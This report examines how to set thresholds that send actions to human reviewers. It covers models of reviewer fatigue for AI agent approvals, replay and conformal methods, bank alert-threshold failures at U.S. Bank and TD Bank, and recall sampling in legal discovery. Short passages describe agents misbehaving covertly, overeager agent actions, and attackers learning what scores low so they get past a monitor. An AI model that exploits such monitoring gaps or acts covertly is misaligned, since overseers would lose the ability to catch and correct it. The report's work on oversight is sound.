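where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until the catch rate reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, the catch rate is 80% at the 60th review and 20% from the 90th onwards.

| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
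|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety follows an inverted U as the escalation rate rises. At first, escalating more actions stops more of the dangerous ones, but beyond the best rate, the extra reviews tire the reviewer and more dangerous actions get through.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. The inverted U follows from that assumption, as Turan states, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. A gentler slope would move the best escalation rate closer to 100%.

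The result also depends on the order of review. In the simulation, each review adds to the reviewer's load, so a harmless action early in the queue makes the reviewer worse at judging a dangerous one later. If reviewers took the highest scores first, extra low-scoring actions would go to the end of the queue, where they couldn't affect earlier reviews. Escalating more would then never let more danger through, even with the same formula. Reviewers can sort the queue this way when the work is already finished, but usually not when an agent is waiting for them to approve a command.

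A second reviewer would help even more. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that one reviewer with a capacity of 50 misses about 36% of them over 125 reviews, while two such reviewers who split the queue would miss about 3%. In this model, the escalation rate affects the miss rate only by changing the number of actions each person reviews.

### When escalating more stops more harm

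Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive, however many they receive, so more review always makes their system more reliable, up to a limit of 90% when people review everything. Turan assumed that the catch rate falls as the load grows, so more review eventually makes the system worse. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

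The end-to-end catch rate is recall multiplied by the reviewer catch rate, so lowering the threshold stops more harm only if

new recall × new catch rate > old recall × old catch rate

If escalating more actions raises recall from 80% to 95%, and reviewers used to catch 90% of the harmful actions they saw, the change helps as long as they still catch more than about 76%. The company would stop 81% of harmful actions, up from 72%, if the catch rate fell to 85%, but only 66.5% if it fell to 70%.

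Turan's figures for a capacity of 50 fit this condition. At the best escalation rate, the reviewer sees 90 of the 125 actions. If danger is spread evenly through the queue, the formula gives an average catch rate of about 82%. Since 22% of danger gets through, recall must be about 95%. Escalating everything raises recall to 100% but lowers the average catch rate to about 64%. The share of danger caught, which is recall times the average catch rate, falls from 78% to 64%, close to the 61% in the simulation.

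Escalating more actions is easiest to justify when recall is low. Doubling recall from 40% to 80% helps unless the reviewers' catch rate falls by half. If recall is already 95%, it can grow by only about a twentieth, so a drop in the catch rate from 82% to 77% would cancel the whole gain.

Even when reviewers aren't tired, human review can lower the catch rate if flagged actions would otherwise be blocked automatically. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security alerts this way, with an analyst who is right 90% of the time. Raising the analyst's capacity from 12% of alerts to all of them cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cuts detection from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst dismisses some real attacks. The same would apply to Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks flagged actions by default. Human review raises the catch rate when flagged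 actions would otherwise run, because even a poor reviewer stops some of them.

Jarmak reports an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which escalating only selected cases to people improved the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment tested agents that were misbehaving covertly, and the gain may differ at other thresholds or in ordinary work.

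### What studies of people have measured

There is little direct evidence on how reviewers of agent actions tire, apart from Anthropic's tester study, in which catches fell over a session.

Hossain and colleagues show how well people review agent requests when they are fresh. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained raw invoice rows that the agent had copied several steps earlier. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a plain prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt stated the user's restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps.

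The reviewer catch rate was therefore 45% with the plain prompt and 76% with the best one, in sessions of about 20 minutes. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the same facts raised the catch rate to 67.5%, and the best prompt's advantage over that log could be due to chance. The participants were unpaid and recruited through social media, so experienced staff might do better. Turan's reviewer starts with a catch rate of 100%, which Turan concedes is too high.

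Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds with the better prompt and 16 with the plain one. With the plain prompt, they could review twice as many actions in the same time, but even if that raised recall to 100%, they would stop 45% of the harm. With the better prompt, they would stop as much at 59% recall. In this case, giving each review more time stops more harm than reviewing more actions, unless recall is very low.

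In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews over months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

This pattern fits reviewers who have stopped looking closely, but it would also appear if the agents had improved, and all four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't tell whether reviewers missed more faults. If the effect comes from habit, rest between sessions might not fix it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

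*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) is not about AI agents, but it comes closest to measuring how reviewers' accuracy changes with workload. It measured people's true- and false-positive rates at four workloads, in two-minute rounds, with 18 samples. A simple model in which each task takes 12 seconds came within 0.1 of the measured rates. In that model, a person can properly judge up to about ten tasks per round. The limit is time, which resets each round, whereas Turan's reviewer never recovers.

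Time pressure may also make people's errors more severe without making them more frequent. Jarmak cites a computational pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues that found this for errors from over-reliance on the software. A catch rate that counts every miss equally would not show the increase in severity.

Users also describe giving up on review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. A threshold that produces too many prompts can therefore lead a user to turn them off, which immediately reduces the catch rate to zero.

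Companies can't rely on reviewers to notice their own decline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. None of this work gives a curve that a company could use instead of Turan's assumed one, and Turan says the next step is a study to measure it.

### Testing thresholds on saved runs

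A company can compare many thresholds without running its agent again for each one. The idea grew out of research on learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Chatrath and colleagues trace this research to Chow's reject rule, an early account of when a classifier should decline to answer. Most of the research assumed that the expert's accuracy never changes, though Turan credits a later system, FALCON, with accounting for fatigue.

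READY, the method of Chatrath and colleagues, first runs the agent on every case with no human involved and saves each answer, the agent's confidence and whether the answer was right. It then replays these records under different thresholds to calculate how many cases each would send to people and how reliable the combined system would be. It picks the threshold that sends the fewest cases to people while meeting the reliability target on half the cases, then tests that threshold on the other half. The threshold passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on reliability also meets the target.

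The second test matters because a threshold chosen to fit one set of cases tends to do worse on the next. Of the thresholds that just met the target on the first half, only 46% passed on the second. With a required margin of five percentage points, 95% passed. At a target of 76%, the agent GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of its cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the estimate's lower bound was 72.5%.

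Some scores also allow few thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five distinct values across its audits, and the only threshold that met the target with the margin sent every case to a person.

READY also estimates how much reviewer fatigue each agent's chosen threshold could withstand, by calculating the lowest human success rate at which it would still pass. For GPT-5.6 Luna that rate was 89.0%, barely below the assumed 90%, so a slight drop in reviewers' success rate would have made the threshold fail. For Opus 5 it was 69.0%. A company unsure of its reviewers has good reason to prefer the Opus 5 arrangement, which also sends them about half as many cases.

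Replay works here because the clinician sees the case only after the agent has finished. When a person approves commands during a task, each denial changes what the agent does next, so a company can't use the saved run to work out what would have happened under a different threshold. It would have to run or simulate the agent again for each one.

### Guaranteeing an average miss rate

Another method sets the threshold from labelled harmful cases alone. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to keep the expected value of an error rate below a chosen limit, α, without assuming a particular data distribution. For a routing rule, the error is a harmful action that scores below the threshold.

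The company takes n labelled harmful cases and counts how many each candidate threshold would miss. A threshold qualifies if

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen case as a miss, which makes the test slightly strict. The company picks the highest threshold that passes, since it sends the fewest actions to people. Harmless cases don't enter the calculation, because it measures only how often the rule misses harmful ones. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the same calculation to hazardous orders for synthetic DNA.

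Anthropic's sample of real overeager actions has 52 labelled cases. With that many cases and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 4, since (4 + 1)/(52 + 1) is 9.4% and a fifth miss would raise the figure to 11.3%. With fewer than nine cases, no threshold can meet the 10% limit, because even zero misses in eight cases gives 1/9, or 11.1%. The company must then escalate everything. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled cases.

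The guarantee holds on average over the sets of labelled cases the company might have drawn and over the next harmful action. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the miss rate and 1,000 labelled images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

With only 52 cases, the spread is much wider. If no two scores are tied, a threshold that misses 4 of the 52 has about a 40% chance of a true false-negative rate above 10%, and about a 9% chance of one above 15%. A company that wanted to be 95% sure that its threshold's true false-negative rate was below 10% could allow only 1 miss.

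The method also assumes that future harmful actions resemble the labelled ones or, as *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) puts it informally, that the labelled data is a representative sample for the new case. A new agent model, a new kind of task or an attacker who learns what scores low can break this assumption. Suppose the threshold misses 10% of familiar harmful actions but 53% of those in an area it wasn't built for, as Yang's text-matching rules did. If one harmful action in ten came from the new area, the overall miss rate would be about 14%. *CRC-Screen* accounts for such shifts by adding to the limit a term that grows with the difference between the old and new scores.

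Even when the assumption holds, the method controls recall but not the length of the queue. On Turan's hard set, meeting a strict limit on misses would have meant flagging nearly every safe action. The company still has to check whether its reviewers can handle the resulting queue, and raise α or hire more reviewers if they can't.

If the labelled cases all come from the review queue, they include only harm that an earlier rule flagged, and the calculation could certify a 10% miss rate for a rule that misses far more. To correct this, the company needs harmful examples from the actions that were not sent to review.

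## Bank transaction alerts: testing below the threshold

Banks also need to find harm that their rules missed, and some do this by investigating a sample of transactions that fell just short of triggering a review. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A large bank handles too many transactions for people to read, so software selects a few for investigators. U.S. Bank sampled below its thresholds for about five years, found a great deal of suspicious activity, and then stopped sampling. TD Bank left most of its transactions out of its monitoring software, so this kind of test would not have reached them.

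### From transaction to report

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, describes the usual process. Software checks transactions against scenarios, rules that each look for a particular pattern, such as large cash deposits by a business. If a transaction or group of transactions meets a scenario's parameters, often a dollar threshold, the software generates an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to escalate it for further investigation or for a suspicious activity report to FinCEN.

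The scenarios and their thresholds are therefore a routing rule, and the analysts are its reviewers. Recall is the share of reportable transactions that reach an analyst. Unlike an agent's command that waits for approval, a transaction has usually gone through by the time an analyst sees it, so catching it means reporting it to the authorities and may not prevent the harm.

"Suspicious" is also a weaker label than "criminal". A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money is illegal, or if it knows of no reasonable explanation for the transaction after examining the facts. Some correct reports will therefore concern honest customers. The yield of an investigation, the share of alerts that lead to a report, measures how often investigators found something suspicious rather than how often they found a crime.

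### Alert limits set by staffing

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank limited its alerts. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank configured its monitoring software, Searchspace, to generate a fixed number of alerts each month. It also ran 22 queries, each for a different sign of suspicious activity, and capped the six that produced the most alerts. The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had only 30 as late as 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

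A fixed number of alerts has the same weakness as Meta's percentile thresholds, because the queue stays the same length however much suspicious activity there is. U.S. Bank cut the limit on its main scoring tool from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. When a new head of anti-money-laundering ordered an end to that limit, staff replaced it with a score threshold. The threshold looked like a judgement about risk, but staff had chosen it to produce about 500 alerts, which kept the old staffing limit in place.

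Two other practices kept alerts from investigators. After an account triggered an alert, the bank's queries ignored that account for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates), and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Counting all those alerts as routed to a reviewer would greatly overstate recall.

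Limiting alerts can be reasonable, since reviewers with too long a queue may catch less. TD Bank had more alerts than its staff could handle. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018 and left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. (TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order.) But U.S. Bank treated its number of investigators as fixed and limited how much risk it examined to match. Its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warned it several times against this.

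### How the test works

Below-threshold testing shows what a bank would find if it moved a threshold. Suppose a query generates an alert whenever an account receives at least $50,000 in cash in a month. It produces 400 alerts a month, and 120 of them lead to a report, a yield of 30%. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose a band just under the threshold, such as the 300 accounts that received between $45,000 and $50,000.
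2. Draw a random sample from the band, say 60 accounts.
3. Have investigators examine each one as if it had triggered an alert.
4. Calculate the yield. If 15 of the 60 warrant a report, the yield is 25%, which implies about 75 missed reports in the whole band.
5. Compare this with the yield above the threshold and decide whether to lower it. Here, 300 more alerts a month would produce about 75 more reports, or one for every four investigations.

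A yield below 30% in the band doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place, because the 30% is an average over all the alerts, including the most extreme ones. Accounts just above the threshold probably look much like those just below it. The bank has to decide how many investigations it is willing to carry out for one more report. If it lowers the threshold, it can test the next band down and continue until the yield no longer justifies the work.

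The test also puts an upper limit on recall. If the query leads to 120 reports and misses 75 in the band, its recall on the activity it was designed to find is at most 120/195, or about 62%. Any suspicious accounts further below the threshold would lower recall further. With a sample of 60, the band's true yield could plausibly be from 16% to 37%, which puts the limit between 52% and 72%. This range assumes that the investigators judged every account correctly.

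### What U.S. Bank found

U.S. Bank ran these tests from 2007 until April 2012. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a report. The share varied widely between tests. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that it regularly exceeded 25% and was as high as 80%.

At a yield of 50%, every two extra investigations would have produced one more report. Suspicious activity was still common where the bank stopped looking. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank kept the caps and ended the tests.

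After the OCC took action in 2015, the bank had to re-examine old transactions that its monitoring had missed. These look-backs generated 24,179 more alerts and led the bank to file 2,121 late reports, which FinCEN breaks down by cause.

| Practice re-examined | Months covered | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
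| Queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Transfers through a money transmitter | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

The first two rows, which FinCEN attributes to alert suppression, account for 72% of the late reports but less than half of the money. High-risk customers account for 8% of the reports but more than half of the money. A bank that counts every missed report equally could therefore fix the largest source of misses and still leave most of the suspicious money undetected.

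The look-backs had a yield of about 9% (one report for every 11 alerts), compared with 50% in the bank's own tests. At 50%, the 24,179 alerts would have produced about 12,000 reports. The two yields aren't strictly comparable, because the look-backs also covered other failures and one report can cover several alerts. But one would expect a lower yield further from the threshold. The yield just below the threshold is a good guide to the next small change in the threshold, but it isn't a reliable basis for estimating the total number of misses.

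FinCEN doesn't give the number of reports that U.S. Bank filed on time in the same months, so nobody can calculate the bank's recall from these figures. The 2,121 reports are also only part of what the bank missed, because each look-back covered only six months of practices that had lasted for years.

### What the test can't find: TD Bank

Below-threshold testing doesn't cover transactions that no scenario examines, because they have no threshold. U.S. Bank's money-transmitter business let people without an account send money from its branches, but the software didn't monitor their transfers. Those transfers account for 431 of the late reports, about a fifth of the total.

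The gap at TD Bank was far larger. From about 2011, its software didn't monitor domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers between American banks, such as wages and bill payments), most checks, transfers between accounts at the bank, or many other types of transaction. The Department of Justice calculated that from 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024 the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transactions (more than 14.6 billion) and 74% of their total value (more than $18.3 trillion).

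The software's recall could have been at most 8% if suspicious activity had been spread evenly across transactions, or 26% if it had been spread evenly across dollars. Neither figure is an estimate of actual recall, because the unmonitored transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk, and wages are presumably safer than large cash deposits. The excluded types were still a coverage gap, like the actions inside the Codex sandbox, and even perfect thresholds for the monitored types wouldn't have closed it.

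FinCEN found that between 2018 and 2023, TD Bank processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a property investment scheme that defrauded its investors. The bank began to report them only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and its reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. Nearly half of the transactions involved checks, which the bank wasn't properly monitoring, so even perfect alerts on everything else could have caught only a little over half of the transactions. Checks made up a much smaller share of the value, at just over $40 million.

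Even when a scenario nominally covers a type of transaction, its threshold can be so high that testing just below it finds nothing. TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, in 2017. In August 2020, it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which generated an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But the bank limited a customer's Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use almost the entire limit within five days to trigger an alert.

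Suspicious Zelle activity typically consists of many small payments. A sample from just below $9,000 would have contained few of these, and the bank could have mistaken the low yield of suspicious activity for evidence that the threshold was safe. Customers sent more than $75 billion through Zelle during the period covered by the case, and the bank monitored almost none of it. In July 2021, executives nevertheless told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios.

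Staff can notice what software misses, but their warnings help only if someone acts on them. At TD Bank, one store manager wrote to another about a money launderer's cash deposits, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." At U.S. Bank, branch staff filled in referral forms about suspicious money transfers by non-customers, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate them until June 2013. An outside consultant who sampled the forms concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 reports between June 2009 and December 2011.

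To find gaps like these, a bank has to start from a list of every type of transaction it processes and check which scenario, if any, examines each one. It could also take a random sample of the transactions that produced no alert, as lawyers do with documents they have set aside, but the sample would need to be very large if suspicious transactions are rare.

### What supervisors require

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law on money laundering, requires banks to have their compliance programmes tested by an outside party or by suitably independent bank staff. Banks must also have internal controls, train their staff, put someone in charge of compliance, and keep checking their customers as risks change. None of these requirements sets a minimum recall.

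Supervisors applied these duties to the alert software itself. They expected banks to test their thresholds and document why the settings suited their risks. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered caps based on staff numbers reckless. In 2008, the OCC found that U.S. Bank had not validated Searchspace in line with the OCC's 2000 bulletin, *Model Validation*. By 2010 the bank had validated the system, but the OCC rejected the validation as not independent because the employee who did it was mainly responsible for the system.

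After that, the Searchspace manager wrote a validation document twice a year, and a colleague read and signed it. The manager assured the colleague that signing wasn't a claim to have validated anything. He also wrote that a regulator would probably force the bank to hire outside auditors at some point, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars, but that the colleague would do "until we are forced to go there". The bank therefore had paperwork for an independent check that no one had done. When the OCC (2018) fined the bank $75 million, it noted that its 2015 order had already cited ineffective independent testing.

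TD Bank's experience shows that testing can also be too narrow. Its internal auditors found faults such as an outdated list of high-risk countries and scenario reviews that had been outstanding for years. But FinCEN concluded that the bank's independent testing had failed to identify material gaps. Checking whether each scenario works as designed doesn't reveal transactions that no scenario covers, so validation also has to check what enters the monitoring system.

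### Why a bank may prefer not to know

A bank that tests below its alert threshold must report each suspicious transaction it finds, and finding many creates written evidence that the threshold is wrong. In December 2009, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more investigations. He also described his staff as stretched dangerously thin. By ending the tests, the bank avoided both the evidence and the cost of hiring more staff, and FinCEN concluded that this was why the bank ended them.

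Another reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually cross it and trigger an alert. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. It also did not account for how long the other customers' transactions would go unexamined while the bank waited for an alert.

Executives at TD Bank also had a personal incentive to limit spending. Those in charge of preventing money laundering listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments in their annual self-assessments. The bank also approved changes to its thresholds for high-risk countries only if they would have no effect or would reduce false alarms. Changes approved under this rule could keep improving precision but could not raise recall.

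U.S. Bancorp (2018), U.S. Bank's parent company, put the total cost of its settlements at $613 million, while the Searchspace manager had hoped to save tens of thousands of dollars on a validation. FinCEN separately fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Ignorance is a weak defence under this law, because the government can prove a wilful violation in a civil case by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness.

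TD Bank made the same mistake even after the U.S. Bank case. After the settlement in February 2018, a senior TD Bank executive told colleagues that U.S. Bank had ignored or discontinued its below-threshold tests, while TD Bank did a lot of this work for every scenario. According to the Department of Justice, TD Bank had effectively stopped this testing by then. From 2018 through 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 American scenarios.

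Both cases became public because supervisors and prosecutors investigated the banks, so the cases can't show how common this behaviour is. But they show that a bank can know how to test its thresholds, understand why it should, and still stop testing when acting on the results would be expensive.

### Can a bank's own investigators judge its misses?

A label is independent only if it comes from neither the rule nor the reviewers who work its queue. Labels from below-threshold testing meet the first condition, because investigators can disagree with the software's decision not to alert. These labels usually fail the second, because the investigators belong to the department that reviews the alerts.

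At U.S. Bank, this doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The department had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own misses, and every report it found meant more work. In about 2014, an outside consultant examined 68 accounts that queries had flagged but that fell below the alert limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 50%). That is in the same range as the bank's own results, although the consultant's category, "productive or potentially productive", may include accounts that didn't require a report.

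Blind spots that testers share with alert reviewers are harder to rule out. In 2013, TD Bank paid $37.5 million over a fraud run by a Florida lawyer. The bank's software had generated many alerts on the scheme, but the bank failed to identify and report about $900 million in suspicious activity in time. FinCEN attributed this partly to inadequate training. If the same staff had tested transactions just below the threshold, they would probably have cleared the same pattern there, and the low yield would have made the threshold look sound.

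Pressure to clear a backlog can have the same effect. In 2019, the global head of TD Bank's anti-money-laundering group responded to concerns about resources by proposing, among other things, to look for ways to scale back "review or investigative rigor". Investigators who spend less time on each case will find fewer reasons to file a report, whether the transactions are above or below the threshold. The measured yield would then fall even if the transactions were as suspicious as before.

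A bank can reduce these problems by mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue, so that investigators don't know which ones came from below the threshold. It can also have an outsider judge some of the cases again. In its 2024 settlement with FinCEN, TD Bank agreed to hire an independent consultant, supervised by an outside monitor, to search for past transactions it should have reported.

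## Document review in lawsuits: sampling what was set aside

Sampling just below an alert threshold gives a bank only an upper limit on recall. In lawsuits, lawyers can estimate recall itself by checking a random sample of everything their software set aside.

In American civil cases, each side can require the other to find and hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A large company may have to search more than a million emails and files, so software picks the ones that lawyers read. It may match keywords, learn from lawyers' earlier decisions or use a language model. The software is the routing rule, and a relevant document corresponds to a harmful action. Lawyers use the term "null set" for the documents the software doesn't pick.

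### Blair and Maron's test

The best-known measurement of what such a search misses comes from Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing chosen words, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the suit as a $237 million claim by San Francisco over the building of the Bay Area's rapid transit system.

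The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyer who wrote a request rated each retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as needed. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

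Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Recall averaged 20.0% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 requests reached the 75% that the lawyers thought they had. Average precision was 79.0%. For nine requests, every document the search returned was relevant, but recall was at most 18.9%.

The searches did better on vital documents, but the lawyers had said they needed all of them. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, put average recall for these documents at 48.2%, give or take 15 percentage points. That average excludes 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents.

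### How they found the missing documents

A simple random sample would not have worked, because a typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection. When Blair and Maron tried a random sample of the collection as a check, they found no missed relevant documents.

Blair and Maron looked instead where misses were likely. Suppose a paralegal had searched for documents containing all four of the terms A, B, C and D. A document with A, B and C but not D would be a near miss. Documents with some but not all of the terms fall into 14 groups, one for each combination, and none of these groups overlaps with the original results. Blair and Maron also added synonyms to widen the groups. They drew random samples from the groups and gave them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyers didn't know that these documents came from outside their search results.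 From the share the lawyers judged relevant, Blair and Maron estimated how many relevant documents each group contained.

This method can only overstate recall, because it doesn't count relevant documents that the search missed outside the sampled groups. Blair and Maron wrote that they might not have found even half of the missing documents. If a request had 30 relevant documents in its results and 120 in the sampled groups, its measured recall would be 20%. If another 120 were elsewhere in the collection, its true recall would be 11%.

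The lawyers' labels were unusually reliable. Over the six months of the test, the researchers sent them some of the same documents again, and the lawyers never changed a judgment from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. The main weakness is that the test covered one lawsuit, two lawyers and a simple word-matching program, so 20% is a poor guide to the recall of current software. Few people have repeated the test on this scale, perhaps because it cost almost half a million dollars.

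### Why the lawyers didn't notice

The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different words. In one request, about an accident, those who criticised the company's conduct used the word "accident", but those who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Another request used the phrase "trap correction", but other documents called the same device the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system" or the "Roman circle method", and reports from a test in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

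The lawyers could not tell any of this from the results, because the documents they saw were mostly relevant and they had no way to see the others. Blair's 1996 article uses the information scientist Don Swanson's term for this, the "fallacy of abundance", in which finding plenty on a subject makes it seem that little remains hidden.

The lawyers' decisions don't fit well with the idea that they simply mistook precision for recall. They sent some searches back for more work even though every document returned was relevant, and they accepted others after precision had fallen sharply. Their knowledge of the case didn't prevent low recall. When a lawyer ran five of the searches personally, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance.

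### Elusion and the recall formula

Where relevant documents are less rare, a random sample of the null set does the job more simply. Elusion is the share of the documents set aside that are in fact relevant. If the sample gives an estimate of it, recall follows:

recall = found / (found + elusion × number set aside)

Suppose a review finds 27,000 relevant documents and sets aside 900,000. Lawyers read a random 2,400 of those set aside and find 24 relevant ones, so elusion is 1%. At that rate, the review missed about 9,000 relevant documents, and its recall is about 27,000 / 36,000, or 75%.

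The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the count of 24 relevant documents in the sample. Another sample of the same size might easily have contained 16, or 35. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.64% to 1.49%, which means between 5,800 and 13,400 missed documents. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 67% to 82%, a range of 15 points, even though the elusion estimate is accurate to half a percentage point.

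Vendors and lawyers have often confused these two margins. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, the size needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the example, a difference of two points, from 1% elusion to 3%, would lower recall to 50%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that quoting sample sizes by their margin of error wrongly implies that recall is known to the same margin.

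A search can also have low elusion even when its recall is very poor. If 2% of a collection is relevant, a search that sets every document aside has an elusion of 2% and a recall of zero.

### Sampling all three piles

Lawyers now use this test mainly with technology-assisted review, in which a model learns from documents that people have labelled and ranks the rest. In one common version, continuous active learning, the model keeps learning as the reviewers work and sends them the documents it currently rates most likely to be relevant. The reviewers stop when few of the new documents are useful, and the remainder becomes the null set. A low yield at the end could mean that few relevant documents are left, or that the model ranks some kind of relevant document near the bottom, like the reports on the "air truck". Reviewers can tell these apart by checking a random sample of the null set,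 because the sample doesn't depend on the ranking.

But reviewers make mistakes too, and a sample of the null set alone can't reveal them. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that such a sample can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have read. Gilbert (2018) had already ordered this in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chicken prices. The order calls for a sample of 500 documents that the review found relevant, 500 that reviewers read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded. Here is how such a sample might turn out if the reviewers in the example had also read and rejected 100,000 documents.

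| | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers accepted | 27,000 | 500 | 400 | 21,600 |
| Reviewers rejected | 100,000 | 500 | 15 | 3,000 |
| Software set aside | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

Under the order's formula, recall is 21,600 / 33,600, or 64%, although the estimate based on elusion alone is still 75%. Lawyers use "recall" here to mean the end-to-end catch rate. The same samples also show its two parts separately. The software sent on 24,600 of the 33,600 relevant documents (73%), and the reviewers recognised 21,600 of those (88%). Neither figure relies on the original reviewers' judgement.

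Gilbert's order also applies to purely manual reviews, with a larger sample of 2,500 from the rejected pile. But it assumes that the collection is complete, so documents that a keyword filter removed before the review are in none of the three piles. Given what Blair and Maron found about keyword searches, that gap is a concern. Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent case over neck-worn cooling fans, avoided it because the null set included the documents that matched no search term, as the law firm Sidley explains.

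### Who labels the sample

The party that ran the search usually also judges the sample, and it has a reason to find few misses. Under Gilbert's order, all 3,000 documents are shuffled together, and a lawyer who knows the case labels them without being told which pile each came from or what the earlier reviewer decided. This reduces the problem, because a lawyer who knew that a document came from the null set would expect it to be irrelevant.

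The expert may still be one of the party's own lawyers, even one who worked on the original review. The opponent receives the list of verdicts and a copy of every missed document the sample uncovered, except privileged ones (those that legal confidentiality protects). It doesn't receive the unproduced documents that the expert called irrelevant, so it can't easily tell whether the expert was too strict about what counts as relevant.

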